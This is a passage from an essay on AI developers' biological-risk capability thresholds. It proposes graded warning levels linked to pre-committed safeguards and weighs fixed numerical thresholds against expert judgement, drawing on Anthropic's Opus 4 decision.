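Some critics think that thresholds such as CB-2 are set up to produce the answer "not crossed". Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people build a working weapon from start to finish. Even a developer acting in good faith would need evidence of nearly the whole process to show that a model crosses the threshold, but could conclude that it doesn't because of one missing or doubtful step.

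They propose keeping the current thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels before them. Each level would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how quickly people finish a stage or how often a human has to correct the model. Reaching a level would trigger a safeguard the developer had already committed to, unless the developer could justify an exception.

The decision rule leads to much the same proposal, because each safeguard has its own costs and therefore its own cut-off. Suppose a developer has these four measures, with invented cost ratios:

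| Measure | Harm it would prevent if the model is dangerous, relative to its cost | Use it when *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Review flagged biology conversations | 100 | 1% |
| Block risky biology requests | 20 | 4.8% |
| Limit advanced biology to vetted users | 4 | 20% |
| Withhold the model | 1 | 50% |

Each measure's ratio counts only what that measure adds to the measures above it. At the trial's 14% probability of exceeding a twofold margin, the developer would review conversations and block risky requests, but wouldn't limit access or withhold the model. With a single threshold, the developer would have to respond to a 14% probability the same way as to either 1% or 60%.

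There are good objections to the proposal. More levels mean more tests, and so more false alarms. A developer that bases a warning on one stage may react to progress that doesn't help with the stage that stops attackers. A developer could also treat a low warning level as permission to postpone the difficult question about the top one. I don't think any of these objections is fatal, because the early safeguards are cheap and a false alarm about them does little harm. Developers can therefore adopt them on weaker evidence than more expensive measures would need.

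### Expert judgement or fixed numbers

Fixed numerical thresholds have sometimes failed in this field. Opus 4 would have passed under the limits Anthropic set for its 2025 planning trial, but Anthropic relied on judgement and made the more cautious decision. Anthropic also plans to retire one of its automated biology tests because the grading can pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that might. An expert who notices such a problem can discount the score, which a fixed rule would still count.

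Experts can also combine evidence that doesn't share a scale. A developer has no formula for weighing a 0 from one chemist against a 3 from two others, or a high score in sequence design against poor strategic judgement.

Judgement tends to drift. Each new model is only a little better than the last, so each decision to leave the verdict unchanged looks reasonable, and there may never be an obvious moment to change it. thezvi thinks this process has mostly produced good decisions but doubts that it would catch a sudden improvement in advance. Experts whom the developer employs or pays may also find it easier to explain away a bad result than a good one.

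A developer can get most of the benefits of both a fixed threshold and expert judgment by letting either one trigger safeguards. Reaching a number fixed in advance would trigger them automatically, and experts could add them below that number whenever they saw a reason to. To remove safeguards that the number had triggered, the developer would need a written argument and the agreement of someone outside the company. Under this arrangement, Opus 4 would still have received its protections in 2025, and the developer could still overrule a broken test, but not alone.
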